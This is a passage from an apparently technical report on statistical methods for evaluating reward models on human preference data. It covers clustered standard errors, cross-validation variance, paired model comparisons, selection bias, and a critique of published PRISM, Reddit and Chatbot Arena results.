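Riley and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to less expert raters, and they couldn't test more than three ratings per item. They also recommend giving every rater an equal share of the work, which fits the variance formula, because Σ n_i² is smallest when the shares are equal. The German data supported this, but the Chinese data favoured very unequal shares. They attribute the difference to the Chinese raters' disagreement over individual documents, which made each rater's ranking noisy unless that rater judged many documents.

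In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reach a different conclusion for some metrics. They fitted statistical models to existing ratings, such as a set of 107,620 social media comments with five toxicity ratings each, and used these models to simulate larger datasets. They also simulated two AI models, one whose responses had the same distribution as the human ratings and one whose responses were slightly distorted. They then tested how much data it took to detect that the first was better.

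For mean absolute error, which measures the distance between the model's average response and the average human rating on each item, adding ratings per item helped more than adding items. With 1,000 items, a significant result required at least 25 ratings per item, and Homan and colleagues suggest that as many as 100 could be worthwhile. Adding items helped more for "wins", the share of items on which one model is closer than the other to the average human rating.

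This is because the metrics depend on the ratings in different ways. Mean absolute error is reliable only if the human average for every item is accurate. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer one response and a model predicts exactly 80 per cent. With five raters, the measured share will differ from the prediction by 0.13 on average, however many prompts the test includes. With 100 raters, the average difference is 0.03. Wins depend only on which model is closer to the human average, and a small change in that average often leaves the winner the same. For wins, new items therefore add more information than additional ratings of the same items.

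Estimating the error rate on individual choices does not require estimating an average for each prompt. If the total number of ratings N is fixed and each prompt gets K ratings, the number of prompts C is N/K. The variance due to prompts is then Kσ_b²/N, which rises with K, so one rating per prompt is best if new prompts are free. A developer who wants to predict the share of people who prefer each response, or who tests against majority labels, has a reason to pay for more ratings per prompt.

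### Following raters from item to item

Homan and colleagues treated the ratings on different items as independent, although the same people usually rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, avoided this assumption by resampling real data that records which rater gave each rating. In the DICES dataset, 123 raters each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. The toxicity data has 17,280 raters, and the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch.

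The table shows the smallest tested budget at which Pandita and colleagues could distinguish the original ratings from a version with 30 per cent randomly changed. It also shows the number of ratings per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget. Accuracy here means agreement with the most common human rating.

| Data and metric | Ignoring who rated what | Following each rater |
|---|---|---|
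| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |

Keeping track of which rater gave each rating made the results less certain. The p-value for accuracy on DICES rose from 0.019 to 0.045, although the required budget stayed the same. When the distorted version had only 20 per cent of its ratings changed, 25,000 ratings were enough for accuracy on DICES if the analysis ignored raters' identities, but even 50,000 were too few if it tracked them.

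Pandita and colleagues conclude that dataset creators should consider collecting more ratings per item. For DICES, however, their simulations can't separate the effect of more ratings per item from the effect of more raters. Every sampled rater judged every sampled conversation, so 100 ratings per item also meant 100 raters. If each rater judges only some of the prompts, a dataset can have 200 raters and still have only one rating per prompt. The best numbers of ratings are also uncertain, because each p-value comes from 1,000 simulations and neighbouring designs often have similar p-values.

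### Sample sizes in radiology

Radiologists face the same planning problem when they compare two ways of taking images. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists (the readers) interpret images from the same patients (the cases). The results should apply to other readers and cases.

Treating every judgement as independent can substantially understate the uncertainty, as Lorentsson, Hosseini and colleagues (2016) found in *Comparison of the low‐contrast detectability of two ultrasound systems*. Six observers tried to find a faint object in one of four squares, with 30 ultrasound images for each condition. The study resampled observers and images separately, as in the pigeonhole bootstrap. In one condition, the observers were right 58 per cent of the time, with an interval from 42 to 73 per cent. The naive formula, which assumes 180 independent judgements, gives 51 to 65 per cent.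 Part of the gap arises because the pigeonhole bootstrap overestimates variance.

Hillis and Schartz calculate sample sizes from a pilot in which five radiologists looked for aortic tears in two kinds of magnetic resonance image from 114 patients. They measure performance by the area under the ROC curve and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between the two kinds of image.

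| Readers | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

Three readers are too few because the benefit of one method over the other varies between readers, and adding patients doesn't reduce that variation. A test with three readers also needs a much larger multiplier from the t distribution than a test with five. As the number of patients grows, the multiplier approaches 4.30 for three readers and 2.78 for five.

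The number of patients needed also depends on which readers and patients the conclusion should apply to. With five readers, a study needs 126 patients if the conclusion should apply to new patients but only those five readers, and 213 if it should apply to new readers as well. It needs 166 if the conclusion should apply to new readers but only the patients in the study. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general.

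Adding readers hardly changes the total amount of work in this example. Five readers would interpret a total of 1,065 sets of images for each method, six would interpret 1,020 and eight 1,072. But adding readers reduces the number of patients needed, and patients are harder to find than prompts. Hillis and Schartz also describe a design in which each reader interprets a different set of patients. It usually gives the same power with fewer readings per person but needs more patients in total. This makes it better suited to reward models, because prompts are plentiful and raters' time is expensive.

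## Variation from retraining, and comparing two reward models

The standard errors so far treat the trained reward model as fixed. If the developer trained it again, its error rate would change even on the same test set. The new training data might come from other raters and prompts. The random seed might also differ, which is a number that determines chance elements of training, such as the order of the comparisons. A measured error rate is therefore the sum of four parts:

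measured error rate = M + T + S + E.

M is the average error rate of all the models that the training method could produce from samples of this size. T is the effect of the particular training raters and prompts, S is the effect of the seed, and E is the effect of the test sample. With a two-way split, T, S and E are uncorrelated, so their variances add. In the running example, the standard deviation of E is 1.64 points.

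E is the only error in an estimate of the tested model's own error rate, M + T + S. If the estimate is meant for the training method's average, M, then T and S also count as error. Published intervals rarely include T, S and E together.

| Reported figure | Test raters and prompts | Training raters and prompts | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive standard error, one model | Partly | No | No |
| Two-way clustered standard error, one model | Yes | No | No |
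| Spread over several seeds, one test set | No | No | Yes |
| Spread over cross-validation folds | Partly | Partly | Yes, if each fold has its own seed |
| Nested cross-validation, independent data | Yes | Yes | Yes, if each fit has its own seed |

The spread in a result such as "30.0 ± 0.6 per cent over five seeds" leaves out the 1.64 points that come from the choice of test raters and prompts. It is therefore not a confidence interval for the error rate, though it is easily mistaken for one.

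### Why the spread of the folds is too small

Cross-validation does not solve the problem, because folds with their own training and test sets are still not independent. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their comparisons, and each test fold is part of the training data for the other four. Two-way splits on diagonal blocks are not independent either, and any two of their training sets share 56 per cent of their comparisons.

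Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, analysed this dependence for independent observations. With n observations in K folds of m each, the variance of the cross-validation estimate is

(σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ) / n.

σ² is the variance of a single error. ω is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and it is positive when some training sets produce better models than others. γ is the covariance of two errors in different folds, which arises because the training sets overlap and each fold is used for both training and testing.

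Analysts often estimate the variance of the overall average by dividing the variance between the K fold averages by K. On average, this estimate is too small by γ. For example, if each fold's error rate has a variance of 4 squared points and γ is 1, the true variance of the average over five folds is (4 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 1.6. The expected variance between the folds is only 4 − 1 = 3, because the part common to all folds doesn't make them differ, so the usual estimate is 3 / 5 = 0.6. This gives a standard error of 0.77 points instead of 1.26.

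No formula based on the same errors can fix this for every distribution. Bengio and Grandvalet show that an unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of products of two errors. The expected value of each product is a covariance plus μ², where μ is the expected error. To match the true variance, the weights on the three kinds of product must add up to 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, for a total of 1, but to cancel μ² the total must be 0. Repeating cross-validation with new folds doesn't help, because every run uses the same data.

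This difficulty does not arise with a fixed test set. For one trained model, the results on two comparisons with no common rater or prompt have zero covariance, so the products of such results can be weighted to cancel μ². Cross-validation has no pairs known to be uncorrelated, because any two errors may be correlated.

The missing terms can be large. In Bengio and Grandvalet's simulations of linear regression with 30 inputs, γ contributed a lot to the variance in small samples but little in large ones. When the data contained outliers, it contributed about as much as σ², even with 20 observations per parameter. The result also applies to cross-validated differences between two models.

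### Nadeau and Bengio's correction

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a simple adjustment for repeated random splits. Suppose the analyst makes J random splits, and the J error rates have a sample variance of s². If the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of their average is

s² × (1/J + ρ / (1 − ρ)).

The correlation is unknown, so the correction sets it equal to the share of the data in the test set, which makes the second term n_test / n_train. With 25 splits that each train on 90 per cent of the data, the bracket is 0.04 + 0.11 = 0.15 instead of 0.04, so the standard error nearly doubles. Adding more splits reduces only the first term.

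The value of ρ is a guess. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, object that the correction depends on the sample size and never estimates the covariance that causes the problem. The correction still works fairly well in practice. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), a large benchmark of interval methods, recommends it, among other methods, with at least 25 splits and 90 per cent of the data in training.

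It is unclear how to apply the correction to a two-way split. In the dataset of 250 raters and 2,000 prompts, the ratio of test to training data is 2,000 / 32,000 = 0.06 for comparisons but 50 / 200 = 0.25 for raters. With 25 splits, the ratio for raters gives a standard error 1.7 times as large, so it is the safer choice, but no theory supports either ratio for crossed data.

### What cross-validation estimates

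A developer might cross-validate a method, train a final model on all the data and report the cross-validated error as that model's error. Bates and colleagues prove that, for linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares with normally distributed noise, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on different samples from the same population better than it estimates the error of the final model.

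The proof relies on the classical fact that, in least squares with fixed inputs, the fitted coefficients are independent of the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the fitted values. The final model's true error depends only on its coefficients. The cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, because adding any linear function of the inputs to the outcomes changes the predictions by the same amount and leaves the held-out errors unchanged. The two errors are therefore independent, so cross-validation on the model's own training data estimates that particular model's error no better than cross-validation on another dataset with the same inputs and new outcomes.

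The proof doesn't cover reward models. In simulations of logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the estimate and the final model's error, and regularised regression also showed a weak correlation. A developer who needs to know the error of a particular reward model should therefore test that model on held-out data.

Naive intervals from cross-validation can also be much too narrow. In one simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 inputs, nominal 90 per cent intervals missed the true error 31 per cent of the time and should have been about 1.6 times as wide. The table gives other results from Bates and colleagues, including some for their own method, nested cross-validation. It shows how often each method's intervals missed the error of the model at hand, which would be 10 per cent of the time for an accurate method.

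| Data | Naive interval misses | Nested interval misses | Nested width relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated classes, 100 observations, 20 inputs | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Simulated classes, 90 observations, 1,000 inputs | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Simulated classes, 200 observations, 1,000 inputs | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Crop types from radar, 50 observations, 174 inputs | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |
| Crime rates, 50 communities, 99 inputs | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |

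These datasets are tiny compared with preference data, and Bates and colleagues expect naive intervals to improve as the number of observations per input variable grows. But a fine-tuned language model has far more parameters than there are comparisons to train it on, so their results don't show how large a preference dataset would have to be for naive intervals to be accurate.

### Nested cross-validation for intervals

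This procedure has the same name as the one for choosing settings, but its purpose is to measure how far a cross-validation estimate tends to be from the truth:

1. Divide the data at random into K folds and set one aside.
2. Run cross-validation on the other K − 1 folds to get an estimated error.
3. Train a model on all K − 1 folds and measure its error on the fold set aside. Square the difference between this error and the estimate from step 2.
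4. Estimate the variance of the error measured in step 3, which for independent data is the variance of the losses divided by their number.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each fold set aside in turn, and repeat everything with many new divisions.
6. Subtract the average result of step 4 from the average result of step 3.

The squared difference in step 3 is too large because the fold set aside is a finite sample. Step 6 removes this excess and leaves the mean squared error of the cross-validation estimate. Bates and colleagues multiply this error by (K − 1)/K to allow for the smaller dataset in step 2, then take the square root as the standard error. They also keep the standard error between the naive one and √K times that value. Comparing the nested estimate with the ordinary cross-validation estimate gives a correction for the smaller training sets.

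Nested cross-validation needs too many fits for most reward models. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, count K(K + 1)/2 fits for each division of the data into K folds, or 3,000 fits for five folds and the 200 divisions that Bates and colleagues used. The 25 divisions recommended in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* would take 375. Cao and Stringer obtain the same interval from a single fit, but only for squared error and models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training outcomes. Their shortcut doesn't cover the Bradley-Terry loss, even if the analyst retrains only the last layer.

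### What remains unproved for raters and prompts

Bengio and Grandvalet's analysis and Bates and colleagues' method both assume independent observations. The impossibility result still matters for preference data, because a formula that worked for all crossed data would also have to work in the independent case, where raters and prompts have no effect. The positive results don't carry over as easily to dependent data, which Bates and colleagues leave to future work.

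Part of their method extends to crossed data. The subtraction in step 6 is valid if the data set aside are independent of the training data, and a two-way split ensures this when raters and prompts are sampled independently. Step 4 would then need a two-way clustered variance instead of the ordinary one. Sun and Tibshirani (2022) changed this step when they applied the method to the concordance index for survival times in *Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation*. Because that index is defined for a whole set of patients, they had to replace the usual variance with one from a jackknife, which measures the influence of each observation. In their simulations, the nested intervals had accurate coverage, unlike the naive ones.

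Nobody has proved that the resulting intervals have the right coverage for crossed preference data. The two-way clustered variance is unreliable in blocks with few raters, and the factor (K − 1)/K assumes that the variance depends on the number of independent observations. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* found that every available method fails in some settings, even for independent data.

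### A procedure with ten fits

A developer who can afford about ten fits can measure the main sources of variation separately. In the dataset of 250 raters and 2,000 prompts, the steps are:

1. Hold out 50 raters and 400 prompts as a fixed two-way test set of 2,000 comparisons.
2. Train five reward models on all 32,000 training comparisons, each with a different seed.
3. Draw 200 raters with replacement from the 200 training raters, and train a model on all the comparisons of the raters drawn, counting a rater twice if drawn twice. Do this five times, with a new seed each time.
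4. Test all ten models on the same 2,000 comparisons.
5. Calculate the variance of the five error rates from step 2 and of the five from step 3.

Suppose these variances are 0.40 and 0.90 squared points. Both include some noise from the test set, because two equally good models still make different errors on a finite sample. Half the squared standard error of the difference between two models, calculated by the paired method below, measures this noise. If it is 0.20, the variance due to the seed is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 and the variance due to the training raters is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. For a claim about the training method based on one model, the standard error is then

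√(2.70 + 0.20 + 0.50) = 1.84 points,

compared with 1.64 for a claim about the model itself.

A variance estimated from five fits is as imprecise as one estimated from five raters, so the estimate of 0.50 has a standard deviation of about 0.70. The procedure can therefore detect a large effect of the training raters but can't rule out an effect.

The procedure also doesn't measure the effect of changing the training prompts, which would need further runs with resampled prompts. Nor does it measure the effects of changing the starting language model or the settings, which are the same for all ten models. The average error in step 3 will probably be too high, because each sample contains only about 126 different raters. Only the spread is useful, and it may also be somewhat too large for the same reason.

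### Two reward models on the same comparisons

Suppose reward model A, with the error rate of 30 per cent from the running example, has a rival, B, whose error rate on the same 2,000 comparisons is 28 per cent. If B's standard error is also 1.64 points, the two 95 per cent intervals overlap for a little over two thirds of their length. Treating the two results as if they came from separate test sets gives the difference a standard error of

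√(1.64² + 1.64²) = 2.3 points.

The difference is then only 0.9 standard errors from zero.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models faced the same raters and prompts. A rater with unusual tastes contradicts both of them, and a vague prompt is hard for both. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question. For preference data, the difference is

d_ij = e_ij(A) − e_ij(B),

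which is 1 if only A is wrong, −1 if only B is wrong and 0 otherwise. The analyst then calculates the two-way clustered standard error as before, with d_ij in place of e_ij. Miller's paired formula allows for only one kind of cluster.

In this constructed example, the variance components of the differences are 0.0005 for raters, 0.006 for prompts and 0.09 for the remainder. With 40 comparisons per rater and five per prompt, the variance is

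(40 × 0.0005 + 5 × 0.006 + 0.09) / 2,000 = 0.00007.

The standard error is 0.84 points, and the difference is 2.4 standard errors from zero. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points in favour of B. Separate test sets would need nearly eight times as many raters, prompts and comparisons to match this precision.

The result depends on the few comparisons where the models disagree. There are about 194 of these, of which B predicts 117 correctly and A predicts 77. Ignoring the clusters would put the difference 2.9 standard errors from zero, so a paired analysis still has to account for clustering.

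Pairing helps less when the difference in accuracy between the models varies from rater to rater. For example, an adaptive reward model may do much better than a pooled one for people with unusual tastes and no better for everyone else. If this variation raised the rater component to 0.005, the standard error would be 1.26 points and a 2-point difference would no longer be significant. The remedy is again to add raters rather than collect more comparisons from the same people.

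The same calculation can help in choosing the size of the test set. If B's true advantage is 2 points, a test set like this one would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent level. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 2,750 comparisons, with proportionally more raters and prompts.

Readers of published results usually can't do a paired analysis of two reward models, because they can't tell from two error rates and their standard errors how often the models fail on the same comparisons. Miller asks developers to report paired differences with their standard errors and the correlation between the scores. Releasing each model's prediction for every comparison, with rater and prompt identifiers, would let others make model comparisons that the developer did not.

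### From better model to better method

The paired result supports the claim that this trained model B is better than this trained model A. A claim that B's training method is better must also account for variation from retraining. If each method has a seed variance of 0.20, as in the ten-fit example, the variance of the difference rises from 0.70 to 1.10 squared points. The difference is then 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of significance. Averaging over five seeds for each method would raise this to about 2.3 standard errors.

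The choice of training raters may affect both methods equally, in which case the effect cancels out of the difference between them. If its effects on the two methods are unrelated, they add another 2 × 0.50 = 1.00 to the variance of the difference, and with one seed per method the difference is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. The developer can find out by training both methods on the same resampled raters and measuring how much the difference between them varies.

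### The best of many models

A developer who tests ten reward models and reports the best one will usually report too low an error rate. This bias comes from the noise specific to each model, because an easy sample of prompts in a shared test set lowers every model's error rate together and doesn't affect which model looks best. If the standard error of the difference between any two models is 0.84 points, each model's own noise has a standard deviation of 0.84 / √2 = 0.59 points. If the models are equally good and the noise is roughly normal, the lowest of ten error rates will be too low by 0.9 points on average, and the lowest of 100 by 1.5. The bias is smaller if one model is clearly better than the rest.

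Testing the selected model once on new raters and new prompts removes this bias. When that is impossible, the analyst should at least account for the number of models. If B was the best of ten candidates that the developer compared with A, a Bonferroni correction would divide the 5 per cent error rate among the ten comparisons. The required difference would rise from 1.96 to 2.8 standard errors, so B's advantage of 2.4 standard errors would not be enough.

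Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the models' errors are correlated. The analyst can instead resample the raters and prompts, apply the same resampling weights to all the models, and record the largest deviation among the ten differences, each divided by its standard error. The 95th percentile of this maximum over many repetitions replaces the Bonferroni threshold of 2.8. The new threshold will be too high unless the deviations are corrected for the pigeonhole bootstrap's excess variance.

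Reporting several models as possible winners is often more honest than naming one. Bates and colleagues mention earlier work on confidence sets, which are groups of models that should contain the best one with a stated probability. They also cite theoretical results that comparing two models by cross-validation is, in some sense, easier than estimating the error of either. A dataset may therefore rule out most of the candidates but leave the winner's error rate uncertain by several percentage points.

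### Using the same test set again

Selection can also happen gradually. Suppose a developer tries 20 small changes to a reward model, none of which really affects its accuracy. Each alters the predictions on 16 of the 2,000 test comparisons, and each altered prediction is equally likely to become right or wrong. The developer keeps a change only if the measured error rate falls. The average gain is about 0.08 percentage points per change tried, so after 20 changes the error rate will appear to have fallen by about 1.6 points. The standard error doesn't reflect this bias, because its formula assumes that the model doesn't depend on the test set.

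Developers can reduce the problem by using a validation set for routine decisions and recording every use of the test set. If they have already tuned a model to the test results, they need a new test set with new raters as well as new prompts. If the same 50 raters judged the new prompts, the results would still favour a model that the developers had unintentionally tuned to those raters' tastes.

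## What published evaluations show about new raters and new prompts

Several published studies, most of them using PRISM, test reward models on raters who were absent from training. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) reports the simplest test. It trained a pooled reward model on 21,474 comparisons from 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 5,402 comparisons from 278 others. Without any earlier examples from the new raters, the model's accuracy was 64.00 per cent (95 per cent interval 62.74 to 65.29). Almost all the prompts were also new, because PRISM participants wrote their own.

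Other studies test adaptive reward models, which need some examples from each new rater. Cai, Li and colleagues (*One Adapts to Any*, 2026) model each rater's reward function as a weighted sum of shared base functions, and train the starting weights so that a few examples are enough to adjust them. They tested this on PRISM and on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset in which paid workers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Bose and colleagues used the same two datasets.

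| Study and model | Test raters | Examples from each rater first | Accuracy | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj, pooled | 278, PRISM | None | 64.0% | 62.7 to 65.3 (95% interval) |
| Ryan and colleagues, pooled, 8 billion parameters | 378, PRISM | None, but see below | 64.3% | ±1.7 (95% interval) |
| Ryan and colleagues, with a written persona for each rater, 70 billion parameters | 89, Chatbot Arena | A few comparisons | 72.2% | ±5.3 (95% interval) |
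| Bose and colleagues, adaptive | 643, PRISM | 3.9 on average | 71.0% | ±1.0 (standard deviation over 20 splits) |
| Cai and colleagues, adaptive | About 643, PRISM | Half of the rater's data | 65.2% | ±0.5 (standard deviation over 20 splits) |
| Bose and colleagues, adaptive | 20, Reddit TL;DR | 50 | 66.7% | ±1.1 (standard deviation over 20 splits) |
| Cai and colleagues, adaptive | 20, Reddit TL;DR | 50 | 69.8% | ±0.9 (standard deviation over 20 splits) |

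The Reddit rows use models trained on 150 comparisons from each of 20 other workers.

The raters in the second row were probably not new to the model. Ryan and colleagues trained their pooled models on all the data except the test users' target comparisons, and that data apparently included other comparisons by the same people. They also kept only comparisons on which five language models acting as judges disagreed strongly, so the accuracy they report is for contested cases.

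### Conflicting results on the same data

Most PRISM results for pooled reward models agree. Raj and Ryan and colleagues both report about 64 per cent, and Cai and colleagues report 64.2 per cent for new raters. Bose and colleagues report a somewhat lower 61.0 per cent.

The results for adaptive models conflict. Bose and colleagues report that their method beat a pooled model by 10 points on new PRISM raters. When Cai and colleagues ran the same method on PRISM, its accuracy was 63.1 per cent instead of the reported 71.0, slightly below their pooled model. Their own method beat the pooled model by only 1 point. Ryan and colleagues tested three other adaptive methods on PRISM. All three scored between 54 and 58 per cent, below every pooled model the team had fine-tuned.

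The 7.9-point gap between two runs of the same method is far too large to come from the choice of raters, since both studies report standard deviations of about 1 point. Different training settings may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Both studies also scored the Reddit summaries with what appears to be the same ready-made reward model, without further training, and its accuracy on new raters was 57.3 per cent in one and 62.6 per cent in the other. Differences in training can't explain that result, so the two groups probably prepared or scored the comparisons differently.

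It is also unclear whether new raters are harder to predict than known ones. Bose and colleagues found the drop of nearly 12 points described earlier for the adaptive method PAL, but in tests by Cai and colleagues, PAL's accuracy fell only from 61.7 to 61.4 per cent. The pooled model's accuracy fell by 3.0 points in the first study and by 0.1 in the second. The smaller drop matches what the average-taste calculation predicts for more than 600 training raters. In the first study, the ready-made model also did 1.5 points worse on the new PRISM raters, although it had learned from neither group. Some of the drop was therefore not caused by training on the known raters.

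### The interval for 278 PRISM raters

Raj's interval is 2.55 points wide, which implies a standard error of 0.65 points. The naive formula gives the same figure:

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 5,402) = 0.0065.

To see how much difference the raters could make, assume that their error rates vary as much as in the running example, with σ_a² = 0.006. This is an assumption, not an estimate from PRISM. The test raters supplied 19.4 comparisons each on average. If all of them supplied the same number, the variance would be

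0.006 / 278 + (0.2304 − 0.006) / 5,402 = 0.000063,

and the standard error would be 0.79 points. The 95 per cent interval would run from 62.4 to 65.6 per cent. Correlation within conversations would widen it a little more. If each conversation supplied about 3.4 comparisons and had an effect with the running example's prompt variance of 0.024, the standard error would be 0.86 points.

The interval may match the naive formula because it comes from resampling single comparisons, in which case it is probably too narrow. But Raj describes resampling whole participants for the paper's PRISM intervals. If this interval was computed the same way, it already allows for differences between raters, and those differences must be much smaller than the running example assumes. A clustered variance based on 278 raters has a standard error of about 9 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain why the reported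 variance is a third below the one calculated above. The number of errors for each test rater would show which explanation is right.

### Are some PRISM raters much harder to predict?

Cai and colleagues also report that their model's accuracy was 37.9 per cent for the tenth of new PRISM raters it predicted worst. This looks like strong evidence that the model is inaccurate for some people. They found the same pattern for other methods and concluded that existing reward models predict unusual preferences poorly.

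Even if the model predicts every rater equally well, some rater will have the lowest measured accuracy by chance. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 65 per cent for every rater, and each rater has ten test comparisons. Ten is plausible, because participants in Raj's version of PRISM supplied 19 comparisons on average and Cai and colleagues tested on half of each rater's data. The binomial distribution then gives the values in the middle column below.

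| Group of new raters | Expected from chance alone | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10 per cent | 37% | 37.9% |
| Worst 20 per cent | 44% | 43.9% |
| Worst 50 per cent | 53% | 53.2% |

Chance alone could therefore produce the whole pattern. The raters may still differ, though, because the result depends on the number of comparisons per rater. With 20 each, chance would give about 46 per cent for the worst tenth, so the reported figure would require real differences between raters. A fairer test would use half of each rater's test comparisons to identify the worst-predicted raters and the other half to measure accuracy for them.

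### Twenty Reddit raters

The Reddit dataset, by contrast, has few raters and many comparisons from each. Both studies kept the 40 workers who had made at least 50 comparisons, and tested on 20 of them. Bose and colleagues give an average of 4,000 comparisons per worker, and Cai and colleagues about 3,750. Both studies used half of the 20 workers' comparisons for testing, so each test set had roughly 40,000. The naive standard error for an accuracy of 66.7 per cent would be only 0.24 percentage points.

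With the running example's rater variance, again as an assumption, the 20 raters alone contribute

√(0.006 / 20) = 0.0173,

or 1.7 points, however many comparisons each of them makes. A 95 per cent interval using the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom would extend about 3.7 points on either side.

The published standard deviations for the two studies' own methods are smaller, at 0.8 to 1.2 points, but they measure variation across 20 random splits of the same 40 workers into two halves. The average of 20 raters drawn without replacement from 40 has half the variance it would have if the raters came from a large population. With σ_a² = 0.006, the standard deviation across splits would be 1.2 points. To get the standard error for new workers, the part of the spread that comes from raters has to be multiplied by √2.

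The ready-made reward models give a rough check on the assumed variance, because nobody retrained them between splits. Their accuracy on new raters had a standard deviation of 0.7 or 0.8 points in the tests by Cai and colleagues and 1.4 or 1.5 in those by Bose and colleagues. Multiplying by √2 gives an estimated standard error from 20 raters of between 1.0 and 2.1 points, a range that includes the assumed 1.7. These figures may be too high. A fixed model's average accuracy over all 40 raters should hardly change when the analyst reshuffles them, yet the reported standard deviation of that average was between 0.4 and 1.3 points, so something else must have varied too.

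Cai and colleagues mark their improvements over the best competing method as statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. On Reddit, the improvements for new raters were about 1 point. All 20 splits use the same 40 workers, so a test that treated the splits as independent would overstate the evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the improvement varies from worker to worker, which a paired analysis with 40 clusters could show.

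### Small test sets in Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, people write prompts and choose between the responses of two anonymous language models. Ryan and colleagues tested on 89 of its users. Every accuracy they report for fine-tuned reward models corresponds to a whole number of correct predictions out of 284, so the test set apparently had 284 comparisons, about three per person. With so few comparisons per person, clustering by rater would raise the standard error only slightly, from about 2.7 to 2.8 points if the rater variance were the same as in the running example.

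The small number of comparisons limits what this evaluation can show. Adding a written persona for each user raised the largest model's accuracy from 71.48 to 72.18 per cent, or two more correct predictions out of 284. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that gains of this size fall within their intervals.

Their intervals for language models acting as judges are narrower, about ±4 points instead of ±5. The judges' accuracies are multiples of 1/568, which implies 568 cases, exactly twice as many. One likely reason is that each judge saw every pair in both orders and the bootstrap counted the two answers separately. Those two answers are strongly related, so the intervals could be up to 1.4 times too narrow.

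### Simulated raters

The largest experiments, including the one by Barreto and colleagues with the 500 raters described earlier, use simulated raters. Barreto and colleagues found that adaptation helped more when there were more raters and their preferences differed more. This supports their theory, but the size of the benefit depends on how they simulated the disagreement.

Bose and colleagues report much higher accuracy with simulated raters than with people. They used PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models score eight responses to each prompt. Each simulated rater weights the ten scores differently and combines them. In the most diverse setting, the adaptive model was 93.3 per cent accurate for 1,000 new raters, compared with 86.4 per cent for the pooled model. The test prompts were also not in the training data, so this is a two-way split.

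Three features of the simulation make the task easier than predicting people's preferences. Simulated raters never contradict themselves, so inconsistency doesn't limit the accuracy a model can reach. Each comparison is between the rater's highest-scored and lowest-scored responses, which leaves out closer comparisons. In the most diverse setting, nearly every rater follows just one of the ten reward models. The 1,000 training raters therefore include about 100 near-copies of each type, and a new rater is almost certain to match one of them. The effective sample size for estimating how well the method handles new tastes is closer to ten than to 1,000.

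### New conversations with known raters

The clearest evidence from real raters on new prompts comes from a different part of Raj's study. People use PRISM's rating scale differently, so the method fits a line for each rater that predicts their ratings from the reward model's scores. It then pulls each line towards the average line, more strongly for raters with little data. The measure of success is the reduction in root-mean-square error compared with using one line for everyone.

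| How the ratings were divided within each rater | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| At random, in five folds | 8.58% |
| Earlier ratings for fitting, later ones for testing | 7.55% |
| One whole conversation held out at a time | 5.88% |

About a third of the benefit disappeared when the test ratings came from a separate conversation. Smaller training sets can't explain this, because participants held about six conversations each, so leaving one out keeps slightly more data than leaving out a fifth. Under the random split, part of the benefit apparently came from learning about a particular conversation as well as about the rater. The relevant figure for predicting known raters in new conversations is 5.88 per cent.

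The method also needs enough ratings from a new rater to work. It did worse than the common line with about three ratings and better with five or more.

Accuracy can't measure this kind of improvement because a rater's line leaves the order of the responses unchanged as long as it slopes upwards. Accuracy was 68.34 per cent with and without the adjustment, while log loss fell by 5.7 per cent. This gain must come from the slopes, because an offset cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. Raj instead attributes it to a minority of raters with unusual offsets.

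The 68.34 per cent figure also doesn't show how well the reward model predicts new raters' preferences, because most of the 1,394 participants in that evaluation had supplied training data for the model. The figure for new raters is the 64.00 per cent reported earlier. The comparisons also differed, so the difference between the two figures can't be attributed only to the inclusion of known raters.

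### Benchmark contamination

A test prompt is new only if it was absent from all the training data, including data that somebody else collected. A well-known failure to meet this condition occurred in 2024 with RewardBench, a public benchmark of about 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The company Skywork had released reward models that led the RewardBench ranking, along with their training set of 80,000 comparisons. Nearly 5,000 of these comparisons had prompts that overlapped with the benchmark. A language model had written many of these prompts, so the overlap could have arisen without anyone deliberately copying RewardBench.

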